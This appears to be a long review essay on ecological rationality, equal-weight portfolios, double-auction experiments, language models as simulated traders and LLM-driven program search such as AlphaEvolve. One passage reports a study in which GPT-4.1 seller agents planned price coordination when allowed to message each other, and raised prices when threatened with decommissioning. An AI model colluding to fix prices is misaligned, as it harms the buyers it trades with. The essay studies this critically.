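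Simon used the ant and the scissors to make different claims. The ant illustrates his proposal that complicated behaviour comes mostly from complicated surroundings, which could turn out to be false for some animals or tasks. The scissors illustrate his view that good decisions depend on how well mind and environment fit together, which could be true even if both were very complicated. The scissors also suggest that there is little point in asking which side matters more. Alfred Marshall had used the same image a century earlier to argue that it is pointless to ask whether usefulness or cost of production determines a good's value.

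Todd and Gigerenzer use overconfidence as an example of the missing blade. In quiz experiments, people are often more confident in their answers than their results justify. But in 1991 Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting found that this overconfidence disappeared when they drew the questions at random from a subject area. Someone who assumes that a city they have heard of is larger than one they haven't will usually be right, but they will often be wrong on a quiz full of exceptions to that rule.

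Todd and Gigerenzer call behaviour ecologically rational if it leads to good decisions by using the structure of the environment. Such behaviour need not pass the consistency tests that economists apply to consumers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* mentions animals whose current food options indicate what they are likely to find soon. These animals can get the most food over time even though their preferences form a cycle.

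### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

The best-known financial example is the 1/N rule, which means investing the same amount in each of *N* available assets. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the best mix from the assets' average returns, their variances (how much each return fluctuates) and their covariances (how far the returns move together). *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimising methods with equal division on seven sets of monthly returns and found that none of the 14 was consistently better.

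Their earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives an example of what goes wrong. Two assets both return 8 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. But an investor who overestimates the first asset's average return as 9 per cent and follows Markowitz's method will put 635 per cent of their wealth into it, financed by selling the other asset short. This portfolio's expected return is still 8 per cent, but its standard deviation is 26 per cent instead of 20. With ten years of data, chance alone would produce a gap of at least one percentage point between the measured average returns of two such assets about one time in four.

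DeMiguel and colleagues mainly compared Sharpe ratios, which divide a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of that excess return. For a set of American stock market sectors, dividing money equally among them gave a monthly ratio of 0.19. An investor who knew the average returns and covariances for the whole period in advance could have reached 0.38 by optimising, but investors who had to estimate them from earlier returns reached only 0.08.

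DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data an optimiser needs. If the covariances are known and only the average returns have to be estimated, optimisation does better on average when the number of months of data exceeds

*N* / (*S*ₘ² − *S*ₑ²),

where *S*ₘ is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and *S*ₑ that of equal division. The table gives this number for three pairs of Sharpe ratios, the last of which is typical of the American stock market.

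| Assets | *S*ₘ = 0.40, *S*ₑ = 0.20 | *S*ₘ = 0.20, *S*ₑ = 0.10 | *S*ₘ = 0.15, *S*ₑ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 100 months | 370 months |
| 25 | 208 months | 833 months | 3,086 months |
| 50 | 417 months | 1,667 months | 6,173 months |

Investors who must also estimate the covariances need even more data. Gigerenzer has told general readers that optimisation would need about 500 years of stock data to beat equal division. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, objects that the underlying research is messier. The 500-year figure corresponds to the bottom right cell of the table. With three assets, the formula gives 31 years, or about two if optimisation has more to gain.

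Critics blame the estimates rather than the optimisation. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that short recent samples often produce implausible expected returns. In its tests, optimised portfolios based on longer samples, or even on crude but plausible assumptions, usually beat equal division. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) finds that investors with modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimising. For these investors, having more assets is an advantage. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) argue that the original comparison put optimisation at a disadvantage. According to *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025), they found that optimised portfolios that aimed only for the same expected return as equal division did better on most of the original datasets.

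These replies convincingly defend optimisation with good inputs, and they fit the formula, which also favours optimisers who know more. But they don't justify mechanically optimising on ten years of returns. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again no method won on every dataset, though more of them won on at least one. On one set of 24 assets, the plain optimised portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.19 for equal division. But when measured by the risk-free return an investor would accept in exchange for each portfolio, equal division did better on those same assets, with 0.80 per cent a month against 0.34. On a set of industries, the optimised portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.06, against 0.22 for equal division.

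Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, state that equal weights minimise risk exactly when every asset has the same covariance with the equally weighted portfolio, because shifting money between assets then cannot reduce the portfolio's risk. They tested the idea on combinations of 13 forecasts of American stock returns, where the aim is to minimise the error of the combined forecast. For forecasts one month ahead, the best weights were usually close to equal. For forecasts 12 and 24 months ahead, optimised weights did better.

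Optimisation can even lead to equal division. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof about investors who protect themselves against the worst plausible distribution of returns. As their uncertainty about that distribution grows without limit, their best portfolio approaches equal weights. So we can't tell from an equally weighted portfolio whether the investor did a long calculation or divided the money without any thought.

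The rule's results also depend on whoever draws up the list of assets. Someone who divides their savings equally among four share funds and one bond fund puts 80 per cent into shares. With one share fund and four bond funds, they would put in only 20 per cent. In most of the datasets that DeMiguel and colleagues used, the assets were already diversified portfolios, so equal division started from a sensible list.

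### Rules that nobody designed

Vernon Smith applied ecological rationality to institutions as well as individuals. He used the term for the order that emerges from practices people have developed through experience, often without being able to explain why they work. Traders, for example, used the double auction on commodity and stock exchanges long before anybody analysed its efficiency. In his Nobel lecture, Smith contrasted ecological rationality with constructivist rationality, the deliberate use of reason to work out what people should do or how an institution should operate, as when an economist calculates an optimal bidding strategy.

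One of Smith's examples is the deregulation of American airlines. Economists had argued for it on constructivist grounds, but they did not foresee that the airlines would reorganise their routes around central hubs. Smith concluded that reason is good at producing new variants but poor at selecting among them, because nobody knows all the relevant facts. He preferred to leave selection to experience, which can include laboratory trials for a new kind of auction.

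The weakness of this view is that an institution can survive for reasons other than serving its users well. For example, an exchange may keep a rule because the rule benefits the brokers who run it. If survival alone made a rule ecologically rational, the term would explain nothing. Smith's experiments avoid this problem for goods markets because efficiency provides a test separate from survival. They also show that an institution that works well in one environment can fail in another, since the double auction produced efficient trade in goods but bubbles in shares.

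### Structure in place of psychology

Rational-choice explanations account for what people do by assuming that they pursue their goals as well as they can. Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994) that such explanations work best where circumstances leave people little choice. Economists have had more success explaining firms than consumers, because a firm that ignores profit in a competitive market is likely to fail, while a shopper who ignores bargains can get by. Similarly, political scientists can explain parties, which have to win elections, better than voters. A researcher can work out a firm's interests from its position in the market, so the explanation need not describe its managers' thinking.

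Satz and Ferejohn's argument explains well why the predictions succeed, but it makes it less clear that rational choice explains that success. Becker's random consumers buy less at higher prices because the budget line moves, and saying that they pursue a goal would add nothing to the explanation. The argument works better where constraints affect only agents that behave in certain ways. Bankruptcy, for instance, can weed out unprofitable pricing only among firms with lasting habits. Such habits are facts about how firms behave, even if they aren't facts about their managers' private thoughts.

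Detailed rules are not enough to make the theory work, either. The rules of the 1988 asset experiments were completely explicit, yet inexperienced traders produced bubbles. Satz and Ferejohn could reply that those rules still let traders pay any price they could afford. If so, researchers must judge how constrained a situation is by the choices its rules remove rather than by the number of rules.

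In 1997, the philosopher of mind Andy Clark discussed both Satz and Ferejohn's argument and Gode and Sunder's simulations in the book *Being There* and the essay *Economic Reason*. Clark sees institutions as external support, or "scaffolding", for limited minds, much as pen and paper help with long multiplication. Strong support lets people do well without much thought, and standard economic models then predict the outcome. Individual psychology matters more when the support is weak. Sunder likewise describes market institutions as artifacts that help people overcome their cognitive limits.

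But pen and paper are useless to someone who can't multiply single digits, and market rules likewise work only if traders can use them. Tubaro points out that outside the laboratory, an institution can only give people incentives to avoid losses, and incentives work only on people who can respond to them. The word "support" also assumes that the institution helps, which a researcher would have to show for each environment.

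*Models of Environment* (2016) notes that Simon preferred models in which people process symbols to theories of "situated action", which explain behaviour largely through people's interaction with their immediate surroundings. He preferred them even though his ant may seem to favour Clark's view. A person can depend heavily on the environment and still need a good deal of internal processing to make use of it.

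### Why there are no fixed shares

To divide the credit between traders and market rules, a hypothetical experimenter could put random and skilled traders into a market with weak rules and one with strong rules, and measure efficiency.

| | Random traders | Skilled traders | Gain from skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rules | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Strong rules | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Gain from rules | 49 points | 9 points | |

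The figures for random traders are realistic. If a buyer with a value of 1 and a seller with a cost of 0 each name a random price between 0 and 1, they trade half the time. Sunder gives 50 per cent as the expected efficiency of a single-round double auction. Seven rounds would raise this pair's chance of trading to 99 per cent.

Efficiency is 49 points higher with skilled traders under strong rules than with random traders under weak rules. If the experimenter strengthens the rules first and then trains the traders, the rules seem to account for all 49 points. If the training comes first, skill seems to account for 40 points and the rules for 9. Game theorists sometimes average over the possible orders, a method called the Shapley value, which here assigns 20 points to skill and 29 to the rules. That might be a fair way to split a bonus between a trainer and a rule-maker, but no single change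 to these markets would raise efficiency by 20 or 29 points.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two people build a wall by each laying bricks, you can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built. Lewontin was criticizing the practice of attributing some percentage of a human trait to genes and the rest to environment. The usual statistics only measure how much of the *variation* in a particular population goes with genetic differences, given the environments its members live in. If the mix of environments changes, the percentage changes too, even though every gene works as before.

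The same thing happens in the invented markets. Suppose half the traders are random and half are skilled, whatever the rules. The variance of efficiency then splits into a part due to skill, a part due to the rules, and a part due to their particular combination. (The percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

| Markets with weak rules | Skill | Rules | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
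| 9 in 10 | 74% | 17% | 8% |
| 5 in 10 | 24% | 51% | 24% |
| 1 in 10 | 3% | 65% | 31% |

Two researchers could study the same four kinds of market, measure correctly, and still disagree about how much skill matters, because the answer depends on how many markets of each kind they study. Skill would explain three quarters of the differences in efficiency in a sample of mostly badly organised markets, but almost none in a sample of mostly well-organised ones.

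Defenders of such percentages, including the philosopher Neven Sesardić, reply that causes that could interact strongly may barely interact over the range of conditions that actually occurs. That is possible, but researchers have to check each case. It is unlikely to be true of efficiency, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the gains from skill and rules added up, skilled traders under strong rules would reach 139 per cent.

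A different scale can sometimes solve this problem. If skilled traders had reached 99.8 per cent under strong rules, skill would have cut the lost surplus to a fifth in both markets, from 50 to 10 per cent and from 1 to 0.2 per cent. One could then describe the effect of skill without mentioning the rules. But no change of scale can solve the problem for the original table, where skill makes a large difference in one row and none in the other.

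How much optimisation contributes to a real portfolio's performance depends on what the investor knows, and the contribution can even be negative. For the stock market sectors, optimising instead of dividing money equally would have raised the monthly Sharpe ratio by 0.20 for an investor who knew the true average returns and covariances, but it lowered the ratio by 0.11 for one who had to estimate them.

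More specific questions do have answers. The operator of a market with weak rules and random traders can gain 49 points by changing the rules or 40 by training the traders, so the better choice depends on what each costs. If the traders are already skilled, better rules can add only 9 points. Traders don't need skill to reach 95 per cent efficiency, because random traders exceed that level under strong rules. Under weak rules, even skilled traders fall short of it.

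When different traders get different results under identical rules, as the language models did in Ouyang and Sui's asset markets, we can attribute the difference to the traders. Such a comparison doesn't measure how much the rules matter, because the rules never varied. The division of credit between traders and rules may also depend on which outcome is measured, since in ordinary double auctions skill matters more for price convergence than for efficiency.

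## Language models as traders in Smith's double auction

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) put three language models into the market from Smith's Test 1. Two of them left more than a quarter of the surplus unrealised even in the last round. Language models can remember earlier prices, follow an instruction to maximise profit and reason before they bid, whereas ZI-C traders can make a double auction efficient without memory or strategy.

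The market had Smith's 11 buyers and 11 sellers and his equilibrium of six trades at $2.00. All 22 traders in a market were copies of the same model. A round lasted up to 300 turns. On each turn, the computer picked a random trader that had not yet traded and gave it the chance to name a price. A quote had no effect unless it beat the best one on its own side. As in Gode and Sunder's simulations, trades took place at the older quote's price. The traders could see the history of quotes and trades. Their instructions forbade trading at a loss, though the market's software would have allowed it. Each model traded in ten markets of five rounds each.

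| Traders | Efficiency, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | α, round 1 | α, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 91% | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| Smith's students | 100% | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8 | 3.5 |

Smith did not report efficiency, but his last period had six trades and no extramarginal traders, so the students must have realised the full surplus. His coefficient α measures how far prices lie from equilibrium. The students brought α down fairly steadily. GPT-5.4 mini was the only model to do the same, and its efficiency rose from 79 to 91 per cent. Gemini's efficiency fell from 83 to 72 per cent, and GPT-5.4's ranged from 36 to 67 per cent.

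### One cent at a time

Most of the models' quotes improved on the previous best by one cent. If a round opens with a bid of $1.00 and an ask of $3.00 and every later quote moves by one cent, the first trade takes about 200 turns, which leaves 100 for the other five trades.

Traders who move in these small steps risk losing a dollar or more of profit to gain a few cents, though each step looks sensible to the trader who takes it. A seller with a cost of $1.00 who undercuts an ask of $2.40 by one cent would still earn $1.39. But another seller will probably undercut that ask, and the buyers are raising their bids just as slowly.

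The models differed in how wide a gap between the best bid and the best ask they would cross to trade. Gemini's traders accepted the other side's price when the gap was about 50 cents on average. GPT-5.4's traders mostly waited until the gap had almost closed, and they completed only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round. With GPT-5.4 mini, buyers crossed gaps of around 25 cents, while sellers mostly waited. Nearly 40 per cent of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents, but over 90 per cent of its sellers' were one cent. Buyers and sellers are symmetric in this market, so the schedules and rules cannot explain why the buyers conceded more. The average price was above $2.00 in every round.

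Missed trades probably explain only part of Gemini's result. Four trades between the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs would realise 93 per cent of the surplus, but Gemini's average of 4.1 trades realised only 72 per cent. Either the wrong traders often dealt with each other, or the number of trades varied widely between markets.

GPT-5.4 also responded oddly to opening quotes. When a buyer opened with a low bid, for instance, the first seller to reply almost always asked exactly its own cost, which would leave it no profit, even though it could have asked for more and come down later. The model then haggled over single cents, so greed alone doesn't explain its behavior.

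Part of the shortfall may be due to the limit of 300 turns. The instructions mentioned a cap on orders but not its size, so in the first round the traders had no information about when the market would close. Smith called for final bids before he closed his market. Struski and colleagues accept that a higher cap might have produced more trades, but argue that slow convergence is itself a drawback. That is fair, but they chose the limit themselves, and it's unclear how many turns would correspond to Smith's five to ten minutes.

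An earlier attempt, Jia and Yuan's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024), had a final call, ending a trading day only after three reminders had brought no new prices. It ran one session of Test 1 with ChatGPT-4.0, and every period had five or six trades. The values of α were 4.2, 20.0, 11.3, 11.8 and 2.7, and Jia and Yuan concluded that language models lacked the capacity to reach equilibrium. One session is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially as the last value is lower than the 3.5 of Smith's students. The number of trades suggests that the way a market closes matters, although the two studies also used different models and differed in several other rules.

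### The missing random traders

Struski and colleagues report no markets with ZI-C traders, so we can't tell whether the models traded worse than chance or whether these rules would have held back any trader.

Random traders would close the gap faster on average, because they choose prices without regard to how much profit they give up. Suppose the best bid is $1.75, the best ask is $2.25, and all 22 traders are still in the market. Traders who move one cent at a time need at least 50 turns to trade. A ZI-C buyer with a value of $3.25 bids at random between zero and that value, so it reaches the ask 31 per cent of the time. If asks can go up to $4.00, a randomly chosen ZI-C trader has about an 8 per cent chance of producing a trade each turn. A trade would therefore take 13 turns on average, or fewer if other quotes narrow the gap in the meantime.

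Othman's formula for random traders' prices also holds under these rules. With quotes between zero and $4.00, the first trade of a round would typically be 48 cents away from the $2.00 equilibrium, an α of 24. Later trades would probably be closer, since the traders with the most room to bargain tend to leave first. All three models started in roughly this region and Gemini stayed there, so its prices may have converged no better than random traders' would.

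Efficiency is harder to predict. The 98.7 per cent from Gode and Sunder's markets is no guide, because those markets had different schedules, traders with several units each, and a rule that cancelled all quotes after every trade. *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2008) measured the effect of that last rule by simulating 200 ZI-C traders with one unit each. Average efficiency was 91 per cent when a trade cleared the order book and sent those who had quoted back into the queue, but 50 per cent when quotes stayed in the book and each trader had only one turn. All 500 runs with clearing were more efficient than any run without it.

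The market for the language models lies between these two. Its order book is persistent, but 300 turns give each of the 22 traders about 14 chances to quote, and more as others leave. That should help random traders by giving them many attempts at the most valuable trades. The rule that quotes must improve on the best one would hinder them. If the best bid is $2.10, a ZI-C buyer with a value of $2.25 makes bids that have no effect on 93 per cent of its turns. Random traders would probably still do well, because the last trade with any surplus, between the buyer with value $2.25 and the seller with cost $1.75, is worth only 50 cents of the total $7.50. A short simulation could test this guess.

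If random traders reached 95 per cent under the same cap, neither the cap nor the improvement rule could explain GPT-5.4's 67 per cent, and its habit of holding out would be the obvious cause. If they reached only 65 per cent, the rules would explain most of the shortfall, and GPT-5.4 mini's 91 per cent would be an achievement. Even without this control, the fall in GPT-5.4 mini's α is good evidence that it used what it had seen, since traders without memory don't improve between rounds.

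The one-cent program Shaver would make a useful second control. If a market of Shavers produced the same few trades as GPT-5.4, the model's reasoning would have added little beyond Shaver's one-line rule.

Three models are also a small sample, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones. The experiment does not isolate the effect of model size either. The smaller GPT model did better than the larger one, but the two may also differ in training, and Struski and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison.

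### When each trader gets one attempt

Another experiment reversed the order of the large and small models. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) kept values, costs and models the same and changed only the rules. Four buyers with values of 100, 90, 70 and 50 faced four sellers with costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85, so the equilibrium was three trades at a price between 65 and 70. In the double auction, each trader had one turn per period to accept a price, name one or pass. In the call market, the computer collected everyone's bids and asks and matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. In the bargaining market, it paired buyers and sellers at random, and each side made one proposal. The software adjusted any quote that broke the no-loss rule.

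| Efficiency | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92% | 98% | 64% | 100% |
| Double auction | 80% | 89% | 81% | 35% |
| Bargaining in pairs | 54% | 57% | 33% | 81% |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini under all three sets of rules, and also in two further markets where only one side named prices. The models may have ranked differently in the Test 1 market because a trader with a single turn cannot move towards a deal one cent at a time. No model was best in every market. Gemini realised all the surplus in the call market but about a third of it in the double auction, so testing it in only one of these markets would have given a misleading picture of its performance.

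Chupilkin did not include random traders either, but we can calculate how they would do when bargaining in pairs. If sellers ask at most 100, ZI-C traders would realise 18 per cent of the surplus on average. Pairs that never missed a profitable deal would realise 84 per cent, with the rest lost to random pairing. All four models therefore did much better than random traders would, and Gemini came close to the most these rules allow.

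A third experiment did include random bidders. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated ten households with spare solar power and ten that wanted to buy it. Buyers could always buy electricity from the grid at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and sellers could always sell to it at 10 cents. Each kilowatt-hour traded between households at a price in between therefore created a surplus of 10 cents. Each household named one price per round, and the computer matched the bids and asks.

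The random bidders chose prices between 10 and 20 cents, which makes them ZI-C traders. If all households trade the same amount, the number of trades equals the number of bids among the ten highest of the 20 prices, which is five on average. Random bidding thus realises half the surplus. Households represented by GPT-5 mini traded more than the random bidders throughout the 100 rounds. They also traded more than a simple learning program for the first 40 rounds or so, until the program had learned which prices worked.

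Language models can thus beat random traders by a wide margin when each trader has only one attempt, because a trader then does better by quoting a price the other side is likely to accept. Gode and Sunder's traders did not need that skill because they could keep trying. None of these experiments tests whether language models can beat random traders in a double auction with many attempts.

### High prices and collusion

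The solar households traded plenty of power, but the price rose from about 14 to 18 cents over the 100 rounds and was still rising at the end. Buyers' share of the surplus fell from 60% to 20%. The sellers could not message each other. Lotfi and colleagues think each seller noticed that buyers kept accepting and asked for a little more, while buyers preferred a small gain to none. The learning program's prices also ended above the midpoint of 15 cents, at about 16.5.

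Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested whether language models collude as traders. Five sellers with a cost of $80 per lot of metal and five buyers who valued a lot at $100 could each trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. In the basic version, all ten were copies of GPT-4.1. In 10 of the 20 sessions, the sellers could also message each other, but the instructions did not suggest using the messages to fix prices.

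Sellers planned to coordinate more often when they could message each other, according to another model that scored their reasoning, and their asking prices became more alike. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. But the sellers with messages earned less in total, $451 per session compared with $613. They asked for higher prices but made fewer trades. Dividing total profit by the average profit per trade suggests roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. There were only ten sessions of each kind, so the profit figures are very uncertain and the difference could be due to chance.

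Pressure had a clearer effect on prices. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers who did not keep their margins up, the average price rose to $96.26. Without that threat, a warning that a regulator was reading the messages lowered the average price to $86.24. When sellers received both, the average was $96.16, so adding the warning to the threat made almost no difference.

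Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price and anything higher as a possible sign of collusion. The midpoint is a natural standard of fairness, but it isn't the only competitive price in this market. At any price between $80 and $100, five buyers each want one lot and five sellers each offer one, so every price in that range, including $96, is a competitive equilibrium.

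Struski and colleagues add that a high price is a sign of collusion only if the same traders would have reached the competitive price without colluding, and their models did not reliably do so. Agrawal and colleagues also count repeated one-cent cuts in a stagnant market as a possible signal between sellers. But in the Test 1 market, both buyers and sellers moved by single cents, with no messages and no sign of an agreement. Shaver also moves by one cent, and it has no memory. Undercutting a rival by one cent is also a way of competing. This doesn't rule out collusion, since sellers can coordinate without messages. The better evidence is therefore the comparison between otherwise identical markets with and without messages, where average prices differed by less than $3.

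### Who gets the gains

In larger marketplaces, agents also have to find someone to trade with. Bansal, Hua and colleagues built one at Microsoft for *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), with up to 100 simulated customers and 300 businesses, all represented by language models. A customer might want certain dishes from a restaurant with parking, and gets no value from the meal unless every requirement is met. They compared the agents with simple rules that picked among businesses offering the right items.

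With an ordinary search tool, the stronger models left customers better off than choosing at random would have, and better off than choosing the cheapest business without checking for things like parking. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result and also beat a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. But the random rule had to choose from the whole list, while the agents had a shortlist. The study doesn't compare the agents with a random pick from the same shortlist, which would show how much of the gain came from the search tool.

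These agents accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time, even when up to two more were on the way. Longer lists of search results also made them choose worse. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Language models evidently have no general tendency to wait too long, and how long they wait depends on the market and the instructions.

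Even an efficient market can divide its surplus very unequally. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which copies of Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In two parallel versions of the market, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case the two models sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer, Opus for $65 and Haiku for $38.

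Better prices for Opus users don't increase the surplus, but these users also completed about two more deals each, which may have increased it. People hardly noticed the difference. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 who had Haiku in one version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three.

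In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models likewise won bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. But a stronger model does not always get the better deal when the two sides use models from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models over how much a buyer would order and what it would pay. Before counting the cost of delay, stronger models created 98.9 per cent of the maximum surplus, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest group. The weakest models also agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, so a language model cannot be assumed to follow the no-loss rule.

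How the two sides divided the surplus depended more on which company made the model. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers received on average 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model was the worst seller against other companies' models, keeping 27 per cent of the surplus. Within OpenAI's family, however, the stronger model got more. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5 mini as the buyer, against the same seller, reduced the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. Both models in Anthropic's marketplace also came from one family, so its result may not carry over to a market with models from several companies.

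In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five language models bargained in pairs where only one side was fully informed, and they reached a deal at least 97.5 per cent of the time. With all five models, the informed side got the smaller share, whether it was the buyer or the seller, although standard theory predicts that it will do better.

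## Search loops around language models and their random baselines

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method of this kind, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve puts language models inside a search that generates many candidate programs and keeps the best. Random traders did well in the double auction partly because the rules gave them many attempts, and a mediocre model in a good search might do well for the same reason. Researchers have tested this as Gode and Sunder did, by replacing the clever part of such a system with a simple one.

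### How the loop works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs a starting program and a scoring function from its user. The system then repeats five steps.

1. It picks one program from its database to improve and several others as inspiration, balancing high scores against variety.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material.
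3. A language model replies with changes to the code. The 2025 version used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for speed and Gemini 2.0 Pro for quality.
4. The system applies the changes and runs the scoring function on the new program.
5. It stores the program and its score, so that later prompts can include them.

In the matrix problem, each candidate was a search algorithm that looked for multiplication methods. The scorer ran it from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications used by any method it found. The successful program came after 15 changes. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it about 20 per cent of the time.

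*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve. FunSearch rewrote only one short function inside a fixed program. It used a smaller model than AlphaEvolve and about a million samples, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Its developers described the language model as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas" and attributed much of FunSearch's success to the search.

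### Removing one part at a time

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve and compared the results using the same amount of computation. Without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time. In other versions, they left out the background material or used only a small model. Every change made the results clearly worse on matrix multiplication. On a second problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, they tested only the versions without evolution and without background material, and both did worse. But they published these results as curves averaged over three runs, without numerical values.

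The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives figures for FunSearch. The task was to find a full "admissible set", a collection of 3,003 vectors that mathematicians use to build larger structures.

| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program per prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
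| One population of programs instead of several | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | 0 of 5 |
| No fixed program around the function | 0 of 5 |
| A different language model (StarCoder) | 0 of 5 |

These counts are weak evidence by themselves. If evolution made no difference, there would still be a 22 per cent chance that the complete system produced both of the two successes in ten runs. The average size of the sets is better evidence, and it fell most when evolution or the fixed program was removed.

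The FunSearch team also replaced the language model with random changes to the code, such as inserting a logarithm or deleting an operation. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short of the full set. The best run therefore reached at most 92 per cent of the full set's size, which was more than the team had expected. The team had tuned the random changes by hand with good solutions in mind, but the language model evidently contributed something these changes lacked, possibly knowledge of how people usually write code. The comparison doesn't show that the model understood the problem, or whether it did any searching of its own while writing a program.

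Looking up published research helps a search loop more on some tasks than on others. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a loop that does this between rounds. On predicting molecular properties, the loop raised the score from 0.791 to 0.815 with research and to 0.797 without it. On circle packing, it raised the score from 0.389 to 2.981 with research and to 2.735 without it. The loop without research therefore achieved a quarter of the full improvement on the molecular task and nine tenths on circle packing.

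Scores also seem to matter mainly because they determine which programs go into the prompt. In *DeltaEvolve* (2026), a search loop performed almost as well when the prompt showed the best programs without their scores, but its performance collapsed when the prompt showed randomly chosen programs with their scores.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a model writes a correct program 2 per cent of the time, and a scorer recognises correct programs without error. If a search makes 200 independent attempts, the probability that they all fail is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8 per cent, so the search succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the final program might greatly overestimate how often the model writes correct programs.

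Repetition helps much less when successes are very rare. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, 200 attempts will contain a success only one time in 5,000, and reaching a 95 per cent chance takes about three million attempts. The same arithmetic applies to whole searches. Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found its record set of 512 points for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest collection of points with no three in a line. A team that stopped after five runs would have had a 13 per cent chance of finding it.

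A loop can make a rare success likely by reaching it in steps. Suppose a solution requires three improvements, each with a 2 per cent chance per attempt. A model that has to make all three in one attempt succeeds 8 times in a million. A loop that keeps each improvement and allows up to 200 attempts at each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, using at most 600 attempts. With 600 attempts, independent sampling succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time.

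This works only if the scorer rewards partial progress, because otherwise the loop has no basis for choosing which unfinished program to keep. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch. Researchers have since used such loops to find proofs of open theorems, and *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports that a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at this task.

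### Plain sampling at equal cost

Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens. An attempt inside a loop uses more tokens than an independent one, because the prompt has to include earlier programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 runs of three loops on five tasks, all with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. A new program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens in a loop and 4,000 to 6,000 as an independent sample. Comparisons that give both methods the same number of programs therefore give the loop about six times as many tokens.

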